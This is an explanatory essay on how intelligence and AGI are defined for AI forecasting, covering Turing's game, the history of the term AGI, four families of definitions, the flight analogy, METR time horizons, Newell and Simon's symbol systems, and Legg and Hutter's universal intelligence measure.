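# Defining intelligence for AI forecasting: what task-based definitions measure and what they leave out

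## Terms and distinctions needed to read a claim about machine intelligence

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) usually pair a level of ability with a date, as in "AI will match human intelligence by 2035". Companies, governments and researchers rely on such forecasts when they decide what to build, fund or regulate. This example gives a date, but nobody could check it in 2035 because it does not specify which abilities AI has to match, which humans it is compared with, or under what conditions.

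Readers may differ on which abilities a claim about machine intelligence refers to. One may picture a machine that holds down an office job for a year, another a machine that proves theorems, and a third a machine that learns an unfamiliar trade as an apprentice would. These readers would look for different evidence and could reach different verdicts on the same machine.

"Human" is also unclear, since it could refer to the median adult, a trained professional or the best person alive. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, proposes comparing AI systems with a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education. The paper's reason is that real-world situations call for knowledge and abilities that people typically develop fully only in adulthood and sharpen through schooling. A claim based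 on this sample must still specify the level a system has to reach. A forecaster could reasonably give quite different dates for a system that beats the sample's median on every ability and one that reaches the 99th percentile on every ability.

Burnell and colleagues want people and machines to work from the same instructions, answer in the same format and have the same access to outside tools. This is hard to arrange because a modern AI system consists of a model and a harness, the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. The DeepMind group favours testing the whole system. It accepts that the intelligence a tester credits to a model then depends on the harness, which is awkward, as if a calculator made a person more intelligent. Time also matters, since a system that fixes a software bug in one minute is more useful than one that needs six hours. Repetition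 matters because the same system can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Forecasters need "capability" to mean what a system can do under stated conditions, whatever mechanism produces it.

### The vocabulary of a forecast

The forecast target is the event or state whose date or probability someone predicts, such as rain in London tomorrow. The resolution criteria are the written conditions that decide whether the forecast came true, such as the gauge at a named weather station collecting at least 0.2 millimetres between midnight and midnight. An outcome can meet the target without meeting the criteria. If a shower soaks the east of the city but misses the gauge, a forecast of rain is judged wrong even though it rained in London. This gap is small and rarely matters for rain, but it may be large when the target is machines matching human intelligence. Two people could bet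 on whether a system will pass a certain exam by 2035, agree on who won, and still disagree about whether machines had matched human intelligence.

An operational definition replaces a concept with a procedure for measuring it. Temperature becomes what a thermometer reads, and weight becomes what a spring scale reads, whereas a physicist's theoretical definition of weight is the gravitational force on an object. Operational definitions are attractive because people with rival theories of heat can still read the same number off the same thermometer. How much they commit to by accepting the definition depends on how strictly they take it. If "temperature" just means the reading, a thermometer cannot be wrong. But if they treat the reading as a measurement of something separate from it, they can say that a thermometer hanging in direct sun shows the air as warmer than it is.

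Medical skill is harder to measure than temperature. An examiner cannot measure it directly, as one can measure height, so a medical school sets an exam and treats the mark as a sign of the skill. Social scientists call a theoretical quantity that nobody can measure directly a construct, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) also applies the term to the capabilities of large language models (AI models that learn from large amounts of text). Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure.

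*Measuring what Matters* (2025), a paper on construct validity in benchmarks (the standard tests for language models), traces formal checks of this kind to psychological testing, which aimed to measure things like personality that no one can verify directly. The medical exam illustrates several of these checks. It has face validity if it looks like a test of medicine, and content validity if its questions cover every important part of medicine. An exam made up entirely of anatomy questions could have face validity but would lack content validity. Marks should also correlate with other measures of the same skill, such as supervisors' ratings on the ward (convergent validity), and much less with marks in something unrelated, such as a history quiz (discriminant validity).

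*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* treats these two checks on correlations as the core of construct validity, an idea that the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl set out in 1955. It illustrates the checks with MATH and FrontierMath, two sets of mathematics problems for language models. If MATH scores correlate no more strongly with FrontierMath scores than with scores on geography trivia, it is hard to justify claiming that the two sets measure something specifically mathematical rather than a general aptitude for benchmarks.

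The simplest mathematical form of this idea is the latent factor model. It assumes a small number *k* of hidden constructs and a larger number *p* of test scores. In the usual linear version, each score is a weighted sum of the constructs plus an error:

*x*ᵢ = *λ*ᵢ₁*f*₁ + … + *λ*ᵢₖ*f*ₖ + *e*ᵢ

Here *x*ᵢ is the score on test *i*, the *f*'s are the hidden constructs, the *λ*'s are the weights that tie that test to each construct, and *e*ᵢ is the part of the score specific to that test. Two mathematics tests converge if both have a large weight on the same construct, and they discriminate if their weights on the other constructs are small. A statistician estimates the weights from the correlations between scores across many test-takers, but these correlations don't establish what the construct is. A factor that several mathematics tests share might be mathematical reasoning or long exposure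 to textbooks, and deciding which requires a different kind of evidence.

### What a definition can describe

Some disputes about machine intelligence arise because the two sides are defining different aspects of a machine. In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr illustrated the relevant distinction with a supermarket cash register.

At the most abstract level, one asks what the cash register does and why. It adds, because addition matches what shoppers expect of a bill: buying nothing should cost nothing, the total should not depend on the order of the goods or on whether they are paid for in two piles, and returning an item should cancel its price. Marr holds that an operation that follows these rules must be addition. At the next level, one asks how the register adds, meaning how it represents numbers and what procedure it applies to them. It might use Arabic numerals, add the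 least significant digits first and carry. The lowest level is the physical device. A child adding on paper may follow the same procedure as the register with entirely different hardware. Marr also mentions a machine that W. D. Hillis and B. Silverman built from Tinkertoys, a children's wooden building set, to play tic-tac-toe using a standard procedure that never loses.

Marr's levels constrain one another only loosely, so an account of what a machine does leaves open how it does it. Burnell and colleagues cite him for this point. Their framework covers what a system can accomplish, whatever the mechanism, so two machines that give the same answers would earn the same score even if one works them out and the other reaches them by some alien method. Anyone who thinks intelligence depends partly on the method needs a different kind of definition.

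What a system's makers intended is distinct from both what the system does and how it does it. Suppose a faulty cash register drops the leading digit of any total above 999. What it does is add correctly up to 999 and wrongly beyond that, and how it does this includes the faulty part. The missing digit counts as an error because the makers intended plain addition. A tester who tried only small bills would find no fault, and their description of the register's behaviour would happen to match what the makers intended. Marr's top level partly covers intention, because it includes why a computation is appropriate as well as what the computation is, but the common shorthand "what, not how" omits the "why".

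The word "reductionist" has several uses in philosophy. In the sense that matters for forecasts, a reductionist definition replaces intelligence with separately measurable parts and treats their sum as the whole. An example would be defining intelligence as a memory score plus a reasoning score plus a vocabulary score. A list of abilities is not reductionist by itself. Burnell and colleagues list ten, which they call faculties, but they add that the faculties overlap and build on one another, and they report a profile of strengths and weaknesses. Adding up that profile and calling the total "intelligence" would be reductionist.

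None of this bears on whether minds are physical. Marr uses the example of a bottle of gas. Physicists describe its temperature and pressure without writing an equation for each particle, and try to show that this description is consistent in principle with one at the level of particles. Nobody infers that the bottle contains something besides particles. Similarly, a person can believe that the mind consists entirely of neurons and still deny that any sum of test scores captures intelligence. Someone who believes in immaterial souls could also accept such a sum as a good definition.

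### Where the term AGI came from

Many forecasts are now about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that performs at or above human level across most or all cognitive work. Definitions of AGI differ, and some surveys of researchers use other targets, such as high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL), each with its own definition.

The earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is in Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper about arms races which argued that molecular manufacturing and advanced AI would destabilise relations between military powers. Gubrud defined advanced artificial general intelligence as AI that equals or exceeds the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can serve in nearly any phase of "industrial or military operations" that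 would otherwise need a human mind. Such systems did not have to resemble the brain or be conscious. His criterion was that they could replace human brains in tasks ranging from organising a mine or a factory to flying an aeroplane or planning a battle. Burnell and colleagues quote this definition without the words "industrial or military", which makes it read as a broader claim than the one he made.

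The term entered general use by another route. In his August 2011 blog post *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel recalls that he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on broadly capable AI "in 2002 or so" under the provisional title "Real AI", which he thought too controversial. He asked friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Burnell and colleagues, whose paper Legg co-authored, date the suggestion to 2001 and add that Legg did not know of Gubrud's paper. In AI Podcast's *Origin of the term AGI (Ben Goertzel)*, Goertzel dates the start of work on the book to "around 2001 or two", so the discrepancy is slight.

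The book defined AGI differently from Gubrud, who had asked whether a machine could take over a person's work. Its definition required a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control, the ability to solve varied complex problems in varied contexts, and the ability to learn to solve problems that the system had no information about when its makers created it.

Goertzel never thought "artificial general intelligence" was an ideal name. He liked that it recalled the *g* factor, the general intelligence that IQ tests are supposed to measure. He preferred it to "strong AI", partly because "weak AI" seemed needlessly dismissive of existing systems, and partly because philosophers already used "strong AI" for a thesis about whether machines have minds. But he conceded that no real-world intelligence is totally general, and that outside some very abstract mathematics nobody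 has a fully clear idea of what "intelligence" means. He noted that Legg had co-written a paper that collected more than 70 definitions of it.

### Four families of definition

In *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, Kriuk (2026) sorts current definitions of AGI into four families. A reader would have to check something different under each family to test the sentence about 2035.

Task-breadth definitions require a system to perform any intellectual task that a human can, at the level of a competent human. Gubrud's definition is of this kind, and so is OpenAI's, which is limited to economically valuable work. To check a forecast that uses such a definition, one would list tasks and measure the system's performance on each. Kriuk sees this observability as the strength of these definitions, but he objects that the list of tasks has no natural end and that "competent human" changes meaning from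 task to task. He also thinks that a very large collection of narrow skills could nearly satisfy the wording of such a definition without having what it was meant to describe.

A system meets a task-transfer definition if it could learn any intellectual task that a human can learn, given a reasonable amount of experience. The last clause of the book's definition is of this type. Someone checking in 2035 would give the system a new task and measure how much practice it needed. But it is hard to say what counts as learning. A system may pick up a task from instructions in its prompt, from fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task), or only after its developers retrain it from scratch. Broad enough prior training can also look like learning on the spot.

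Capability-ensemble definitions list what a system must have, such as reasoning, planning, memory, perception, language and social cognition. The framework from Burnell and colleagues is a recent example. Testers can use such a list to identify which capabilities a system lacks. Kriuk objects that the list is never complete and that an ensemble of narrow capabilities is not obviously the same as general intelligence.

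Unifying-mechanism definitions equate intelligence with a single mechanism that produces the visible abilities, such as a universal method of inference from evidence, an internal model of the world, or a learner that improves itself. This family of definitions comes closest to Marr's question of how a machine does what it does, and checking a forecast based on one would mean looking inside the machine. But the proposed mechanisms are often impossible to compute or verify, or so abstract that no observation could count against them.

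Kriuk finds none of the four satisfactory and proposes his own measure, which is how far a system configures itself without human tuning. The same system can be general under one definition and narrow under another. A modern language model translates, summarises, answers questions and writes code, so a person who counts tasks would probably call it fairly general. Kriuk calls most such models narrow because a human has to re-prompt, fine-tune or retrain them when their circumstances change in a way that matters.

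People who forecast or build AI deal with the variety of definitions of intelligence in different ways. Some set the definition aside and watch what systems do, and some model only what they can formalise. Others count tasks or jobs, or measure learning or a set of mental abilities, and still others want the intended abilities written down before anyone measures anything. They disagree about whether the definition changes the forecast, and about whether success on tasks shows the ability that the forecaster named. Vagueness matters little if the expected dates for passing a professional exam, doing any office job and learning an unfamiliar trade all fall within a few years of one another, but if decades separate them, "by 2035" has no meaning until someone picks a definition. As for what success shows, a high mark in a medical exam might be evidence of little more than skill at exams.

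## The view that progress can be judged without a definition

People who set the definition aside usually accept that "intelligence" is vague, but they deny that this stops anyone from seeing what AI systems can do or acting on it. Their best-known forerunner is the mathematician Alan Turing, although he replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a quite exact test.

### Turing's substitution

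Turing opens *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) with the question "Can machines think?" and says that an answer should begin by defining "machine" and "think". If the definitions followed ordinary usage, he argues, the question would have to be settled by something like a Gallup poll, which he calls absurd. Instead of looking for a better definition, he replaces the question with one he considers closely related and much less ambiguous.

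Turing's new question is about a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help. Turing asks whether the interrogator will go wrong as often when a machine takes the man's place. Typing hides the players' looks and voices, because Turing wanted to separate intellectual abilities from physical ones. The interrogator can still ask about almost anything, including chess and sonnets.

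Turing also narrowed "machine" to digital computers, and asked whether a computer with enough storage, enough speed and a suitable program could play the game well. He conceded that a machine might lose even if it did something that deserves to be called thinking, because its thinking was so unlike a person's, just as slow arithmetic would give away a man pretending to be a machine. Turing thought this was a very strong objection to the game, but that it need not trouble anyone if a machine did play well, so a win would be much stronger evidence of thinking than a loss would be of its absence.

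He then forecast that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. He left some details unspecified, such as who counts as an average interrogator, but two people who disagreed about thinking could still agree on how to check this forecast. He considered the original question "too meaningless to deserve discussion", but he also predicted that by the end of the century educated people would speak of machines thinking without expecting anyone to contradict them. The obvious way to check this second prediction is an opinion poll.

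Turing only partly supports leaving the definition aside, because he defined what he was forecasting even though he didn't define thinking. He also admitted that nobody could completely abandon the original question, because people would disagree about whether the game was a fair substitute for it.

### The flight analogy

A recent version of the view comes from Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic who helped invent diffusion models, a technique behind many image generators. The neuroscience blogger John Vastola heard him speak at Harvard in August 2025 and reports his argument in *What is intelligence?* (Vastola, 2025). Sohl-Dickstein argued that the Wright brothers went from gliders to short hops to flights of many miles without needing a precise definition of flying, and that a definition probably would not have helped them. Aeroplanes played a major part in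 the First World War about ten years later, even though people could have objected that the early machines stayed up for less time than birds and had less control over their movement.

Sohl-Dickstein gave the talk again at MIT that week, where a listener asked him what AGI was. In *Advice for a (young) investigator in the first and last days of the Anthropocene* (2025), the recording of that talk, he calls the definition an interesting and nuanced question but "almost an irrelevant question". Sohl-Dickstein's slides list five achievements and ask which of them count as flight:

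| Year | What the machine did |
|---|---|
| 1901 | Glided 100 metres |
| 1902 | Glided 180 metres |
| 1903 | Flew under power for 59 seconds in a straight line, then crashed |
| 1904 | Flew under power for 5 minutes, steering in circles |
| 1905 | Flew under power and control for 38 minutes |

One could argue at length over where to draw the line, but nobody today has any reason to. He expects the same of AGI. People will reasonably disagree for a period, which he calls "the cusp", but shortly afterwards, if someone asks whether a machine can do some intellectual task that people do, the answer will obviously be yes.

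The analogy is a good reply to sceptics who say that a clear improvement in an AI system shows nothing because nobody has defined intelligence. Almost anything is hard to define precisely, as Vastola points out, so the same reasoning would support scepticism about almost anything. He adds that Sohl-Dickstein was mostly complaining about people whose dissatisfaction with definitions of general intelligence kept them from noticing progress, which is a narrower complaint than saying that definitions are useless.

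The analogy gives much less support to the claim that the cusp will be short. Four years separate the first and last rows of the table. If the equivalent period for AI lasted twenty years, people would have to plan for twenty years during which the answer depended on the definition.

### Harm without a definition

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that AI far beyond human ability would wipe out humanity, have a different reason for not waiting for a definition. In *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, on the book's website, they observe that a forest fire burns people whether or not they understand its chemistry. People also made fire long before they understood combustion, so a lack of understanding doesn't prevent anyone from building an intelligent machine. They use "intelligence" as a label for something they think anyone can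 observe. Their example is that over thirty years humans won seventy-seven Nobel Prizes in Chemistry and chimpanzees won none, and they argue that whatever explains this difference has to do with human brains.

A danger can exist before anyone has defined it, but a warning has to specify what to look for. A fire service can decide when to evacuate a town without a theory of combustion, but it needs some rule about wind and distance. Similarly, a government that wants to act before an AI system becomes dangerous has to know which abilities to watch for.

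In *When discussing AI risks, talk about capabilities, not intelligence*, the AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna (2023) suggests replacing "superintelligence" with a phrase like "superhuman capabilities". She thinks "intelligence" brings to mind consciousness or human emotions, which a system doesn't need in order to be dangerous. She adds that people dismiss each new achievement as not "true intelligence", and that they associate the word more with being good at mathematics than with being good at politics, though skill at manipulating people may be the greater danger. She also objects that the word has links to harmful ideologies and can suggest a mythical ideal no actual system could meet.

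Others have adopted this language. An AI safety textbook from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, describes the capabilities approach as a focus on what a system can do, how well, and over what range of tasks. Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous* gives a practical reason for this focus. Because AI progress has been uneven, the first society-wide risks may come from a system that is superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre in everything else. Someone watching only for AGI could miss such a system. The technical paper *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (Hoscilowicz, 2026) avoids "intelligence" because the term has no agreed definition, and studies what a system can do "under a stated evaluation protocol".

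Replacing "intelligence" with "capabilities" doesn't remove the need to decide what counts. Krakovna still uses definitions of general AI, including the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", which Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter offered as a definition of intelligence. A commenter on her post points out that a robotic arm's strength is also a capability, so the term has to be limited to mental capabilities. Another commenter worries that listing capabilities separately will lead people to ask why anyone would build a system that is good at deception. A respondent concedes the problem and says that such abilities tend to arise as side effects of making models useful and good at modelling the world. Krakovna limits her proposal to discussions of catastrophic risk, and thinks that people trying to build advanced AI may have good reasons to investigate intelligence or understanding.

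### What plays the part of distance and duration

The Wrights' admirers and critics could agree that a machine had stayed up for 59 seconds even if they disagreed about whether it had really flown. Both could measure progress by distance and duration. The flight analogy works for AI only to the extent that intelligence has similar measures.

Sohl-Dickstein's main candidate for measuring progress is the time horizon, the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, timed people on a range of software tasks and then gave the same tasks to models. In August 2025 Sohl-Dickstein said the time horizon was doubling about every seven months, and that if this continued, a model would have a 50 per cent chance of completing a full day's intellectual work in early 2027. Models passed that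 length sooner. METR, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), put the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

Like flight duration, this is a number anyone can watch rise, but a minute in the air is the same for every aeroplane, whereas an hour of human work depends on which tasks METR picks and which people it times. The tasks were also software tasks, so "intellectual work" covers much more than METR had measured. METR warns that readings above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Flight distance has no such limit, since metres can measure both a 180-metre glide and a flight across the Atlantic.

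Benchmarks have a similar problem, because researchers have to keep replacing them as models improve. Sohl-Dickstein describes how models went from roughly random guessing on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, in 2023 to beating PhD students about two and a half years later. He also helped to organise BIG-bench, a large benchmark, and other groups claimed superhuman results on parts of it before he and his colleagues had published their paper. It is impressive that models keep running out of benchmarks, but a score of 90 on an old test followed by 40 on a new one doesn't show how far a model has come.

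Yudkowsky and Soares suggest something closer to a common unit. In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, they describe the work of intelligence as predicting what will happen and steering events towards some outcome, and they argue that one can score prediction objectively. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the sky is blue. If her score is simply the probability she gave to whatever turns out to be true, an honest answer earns 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 on average, but claiming to be certain earns 0.8. This rule rewards exaggeration. If her score is the logarithm of that probability, then by stating a probability *p* she can expect

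0.8 log *p* + 0.2 log(1 − *p*)

which is highest when *p* is 0.8, so she does best by being honest. Logarithms also add up, so it makes no difference whether one asks about the colour of the sky and the wetness of the ground together or separately.

With this rule, people who disagree about what intelligence is can agree on who predicted a given set of events better, though they still have to choose the events. Yudkowsky and Soares note that the stock market predicts share prices better than almost any person, but this is no evidence of how well it would predict the weather. Steering is harder to score because the scorer has to know what a system is trying to achieve. If Alice hates pineapple and Bob loves it, ending up with a pineapple pizza is a failure for her and a success for him.

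In fairness to Sohl-Dickstein, measurements of distance and duration didn't define flying either, though they did show that flying machines were getting better. Balloons had travelled a long way before 1903, so to call the Wrights first, Vastola has to specify an engine-powered, heavier-than-air aircraft capable of sustained, controlled flight.

### Claims of direction and claims of arrival

The case for leaving intelligence undefined is much stronger when a claim is only about the direction of change, such as "AI systems are improving," than when it is about reaching a particular level, such as "AI systems will reach human level by 2035." A small calculation shows why.

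Suppose a system's score for writing software rises from 40 to 80 and its score for learning an unfamiliar trade rises from 10 to 20. People who disagree about how much each ability matters can still agree that the system has improved, because any weighted average of the two scores has risen. But they may disagree about whether it has reached human level. If human level means an average of 50, someone who gives software three-quarters of the weight gets 65 and concludes that the system has reached it, while someone who gives learning three-quarters of the weight gets 35 and concludes that it hasn't. They could disagree in this way about whether the system has improved only if some scores rose while others fell.

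Vastola accepts Sohl-Dickstein's point about progress but still wants a working definition. He thinks trying to write one clarifies what people are looking for and what they care about, and helps them separate questions they can investigate from questions like whether machines can think. The definition only has to be useful, not perfectly precise. He settles on the "ability to accomplish complex goals under constraints", such as limits on time, energy and memory. Without the constraints, an impossibly large book listing the best response to every situation would count as supremely intelligent.

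He refuses to add a threshold, because he sees no good way to choose one and no use for a sharp line between intelligent and unintelligent things. He counts recognising a friend's face as intelligent too, because engineers took a long time to reproduce it. Without a threshold, his definition can support claims that AI is becoming more intelligent, but not claims that it has reached a particular level. Anyone using it to forecast the date of human-level AI would have to add one. He also scorns people who define intelligence as whatever AI can't do yet, a definition under which a forecast of intelligent AI could never come true.

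The difference came up in Sohl-Dickstein's own talk, when he showed a chart from surveys of AI researchers, whose expected date for AGI had moved thirteen years earlier between 2022 and 2023. A listener asked what the researchers thought would happen. Sohl-Dickstein said that the survey had a definition, but that he had forgotten the phrasing and they would have to look it up. They needed the definition because a thirteen-year shift is meaningful only if both groups were predicting the same event. "Human level" alone would not have specified which humans or which abilities to compare. The forum post *Taboo "human-level intelligence"* points out that even a calculator is far faster than people at arithmetic. Some critics go further and say that a forecaster who omits the definition hides which abilities they had in mind.

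In June 2026 the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving compared the situation to a drive to the San Francisco Bay Area, where vagueness about the destination matters little at first but more as you get close. Drivers leaving New York for San Francisco, Oakland or San Jose can all head west and share most of the route. Once they are an hour away, they have to take different roads, and the answer to "are we there yet?" depends on which city they are going to.

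On this comparison, a definition matters more the closer one thinks AGI is. If AGI is forty years away, a three-year disagreement over what counts makes little difference to plans. Sohl-Dickstein put the consensus in San Francisco's AI labs at two to five years, and three years is more than half of even the longest of those timelines. By 2026, some people said AGI had already arrived while others denied it. The people with the shortest timelines therefore have the most reason to say what they mean by AGI.

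## The view that developers need to model only what they can formalise

AI developers can't leave everything vague, because a computer needs exact instructions. Many of them formalise whatever part of the problem they can, build a machine that handles that part, and see how much it can do. They don't have to claim that this part is all there is to intelligence.

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2020 theoretical paper about keeping advanced AI safe, calls future AI an informal concept that nobody can evaluate formally. The paper substitutes a well-defined algorithm, because otherwise "all design and analysis would be hand-waving". The algorithm needs far too much computation to be practical, but the hope is that its safety features will carry over to systems people can run.

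Over seventy years, developers have gone from formalising rules of reasoning to formalising the achievement of goals, and then the training objective. With each change, they specified less about how the machine should think.

### Rules of reasoning

McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) gave the field its name in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*. They based the project on the conjecture that people could in principle describe every feature of intelligence so precisely that a machine could simulate it. The pragmatic view assumes much less, since a developer can formalise chess without believing that anyone could formalise friendship.

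McCarthy and his colleagues speculated that a large part of human thought consists of manipulating words by rules. On this account, forming a generalisation means adding a new word, along with rules about which sentences containing it imply which others. They admitted that nobody had formulated the idea very precisely or worked out examples. They also listed networks of hypothetical neurons among their topics, so they were not relying on rules alone. Their definition of a well-defined problem as one where a machine can test whether a proposed answer is valid has lasted particularly well.

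Allen Newell and Herbert Simon made the commitment to symbols explicit in their 1975 Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*. They define a physical symbol system as a machine that holds symbols, combines them into expressions, and runs processes that create, modify, copy and destroy those expressions. An expression can stand for something in the world or for one of the machine's own processes. They hypothesised that such a system has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action. "Necessary" meant that anything with general intelligence would turn out on analysis to be a symbol system, and "sufficient" meant that people could organise any large enough symbol system to show general intelligence.

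They presented this as an empirical claim and compared it to the germ theory of disease, which gave doctors a kind of cause to look for without listing the germs. Each new program was an experiment. Researchers picked a kind of task that seemed to call for intelligence, wrote a program for it and watched where it failed. They began with easy, well-structured tasks such as puzzles, games and scheduling. Early chess programs counted as successes if they played legally and with some sign of purpose, and within ten or fifteen years their successors were competing with serious amateurs.

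Newell and Simon also said that stating a problem requires a test that recognises a solution and a generator that produces candidates. For the equation 5*x* + 3 = 2*x* + 12, the test is to substitute a number for *x* and see whether the two sides match. A poor generator would try numbers at random. A better one subtracts 2*x* from both sides, then 3, then divides by 3, and arrives at *x* = 3 without any wrong guesses. In chess the test is easy, since anyone who knows the rules can recognise checkmate, but nobody has a generator that goes straight to a winning strategy. Looking six moves ahead, with 30 moves to consider at each turn, gives 30⁶, or 729 million, sequences, so a program needs rules of thumb to decide which to examine.

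In both examples, a person had already chosen the symbols and the allowed steps. Newell and Simon acknowledged that researchers were still working out how a system could set up a problem this way for itself.

### A formula for achieving goals

According to the same lecture, computer scientists measure a system's intelligence by its ability to achieve stated ends despite the difficulties of its surroundings. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter formalised a very similar idea in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They distilled psychologists' definitions into the one that Krakovna borrows, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and then expressed each part of it mathematically.

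An agent, in their framework, sends actions to an environment, which sends back observations and a number called a reward. One of their examples is a game in which someone tosses two coins, over and over, and the player guesses whether there will be zero, one or two heads. The guesses are the actions, the fallen coins are the observation, and the reward is a dollar for each correct guess. If the coins are fair, the best policy is always to guess one head, which is right half the time. If they are heavily biased, an intelligent player will notice after a while and change the guess. Legg and Hutter think that seemingly any game, problem or test fits this framework. Their measure is

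Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*), summed over every environment *μ* in *E*

Here *π* is the agent, and Υ(*π*) (upsilon) is its universal intelligence. *E* is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the agent's expected total reward in environment *μ*, averaged over any randomness in the agent or the environment. *K*(*μ*) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen general-purpose computer, called the reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, while a long random string usually has no description much shorter than itself.

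The factor 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) is the weight of each environment, and it halves with every extra bit of complexity. Some such weighting is unavoidable because equal weights on infinitely many environments can't add up to a finite total. Legg and Hutter chose this one to reward agents for preferring simple explanations. People asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10, even though the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also fits those four numbers and gives 58 next.

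The weights can decide which of two agents comes out as more intelligent. Suppose there were only three environments:

| Environment | *K* | Weight | Agent A's expected reward | Agent B's expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 1/4 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Second | 4 | 1/16 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Third | 6 | 1/64 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Agent A scores 0.9/4 + 0.1/16 + 0.1/64, or about 0.233. Agent B scores 0.5/4 + 0.9/16 + 0.9/64, or about 0.195. A scores higher because the first environment carries about three-quarters of the total weight, even though A scores only 0.1 in each of the other two. With equal weights, B would score higher, averaging 0.77 to A's 0.37.

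Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played chess at world-champion level, scores very low on this measure because chess is only one fairly complex environment and Deep Blue could do nothing in the others. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude program that records which actions have earned rewards and usually repeats the best one. They are unsure how well a person would do, because much of the human brain is specialised for processing information from human senses.

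AIXI, an agent Hutter had defined earlier, has the highest possible score. It considers every computable environment consistent with its experience, weights them by simplicity, and picks the action with the highest expected future reward. Nobody can build it, because no program can compute *K* in general. The score is also an average over all possible worlds, so an agent with a high score can still perform poorly in ours. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that even if someone could build AIXI, agents that start with knowledge of the Earth would do better here, and that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI.

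### What the formula leaves open

Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that changing the reference machine could alter agents' relative scores. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents, as long as the reference machines were simple. Changing the machine shifts every *K* by at most a fixed number of bits. This hardly matters for the complexity of a very long string, but each extra bit halves an environment's weight. If another machine described the third environment of the example in 2 bits and the first in 6, no *K* would change by more than 4 bits, but A's score would fall to about 0.045 and B's would rise to about 0.289.

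Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, take AIXI as defined by one reference machine and describe an environment that gives no further reward if the agent takes AIXI's first action, and maximum reward forever if it takes any other. If the weights fall almost entirely on this environment, AIXI scores close to 0 while other agents score close to 1. Leike and Hutter also prove that any policy a computer can follow, even doing nothing, can score as close to the top as one likes under some choice of weights. They conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, dependent on the choice of machine.

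They use reference machines designed to cause trouble in their proofs, and they call these machines unnatural. All sensible reference machines might still rank real systems in roughly the same order, but it is hard to say which machines are sensible. An attempt in 2010 to single out natural ones failed, and requiring that a machine be easy to simulate on some standard machine still leaves the standard machine to be chosen.

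Legg and Hutter deliberately left the agent's abilities open. They compare their definition with one that 52 experts signed, which lists reasoning, planning, abstract thinking and learning from experience. They say theirs "does not attempt to specify what capabilities might be needed", because this is very difficult and depends on the task. They treat intelligence as the effect of such capacities, and allow that a machine might achieve it through capacities that humans lack. Even Vastola's impossibly large book of best responses would meet their definition if it earned enough reward.

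Others who judge a system only from the outside want more than this. In *On a Functional Definition of Intelligence*, Sritriratanarak and Garcia (2023) require learning, knowledge and reasoning, and like Vastola they take time into account. They would count a system that only looks up stored answers as skilled but not otherwise intelligent, and they cite François Chollet, whose measure is how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Legg and Hutter leave out computing resources. They say that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call the rat more intelligent for having a smaller brain.

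### From formulas to training objectives

Matt Mahoney proposed replacing Turing's conversation game with text compression. His test, which Legg and Hutter included in their survey, comes close to what developers later did, whereas nobody trains a system on the sum over all computable environments. To compress text well, a program has to predict it well, because it can give short codes to whatever is likely to come next. In 2007 the best programs needed about 1.5 bits for each character of English, while people, who can draw on grammar, logic and general knowledge, needed about 1. Legg and Hutter noted that extremely good compression of dialogue would imply the ability to pass the Turing test. They also reported doubt about whether a powerful compressor would easily turn into a general-purpose AI.

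Developers of language models formalised almost exactly this. During training, a model is given a passage and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which may be a word or part of one. Its penalty is the logarithmic score that Yudkowsky and Soares use for forecasts, with the sign reversed. The penalty is 1 bit if the model gave the actual next token a probability of 1/2, and 3 bits if it gave it 1/8. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to reduce this penalty, which includes no rules of grammar, arithmetic or manners, and repeats the process over an enormous amount of text.

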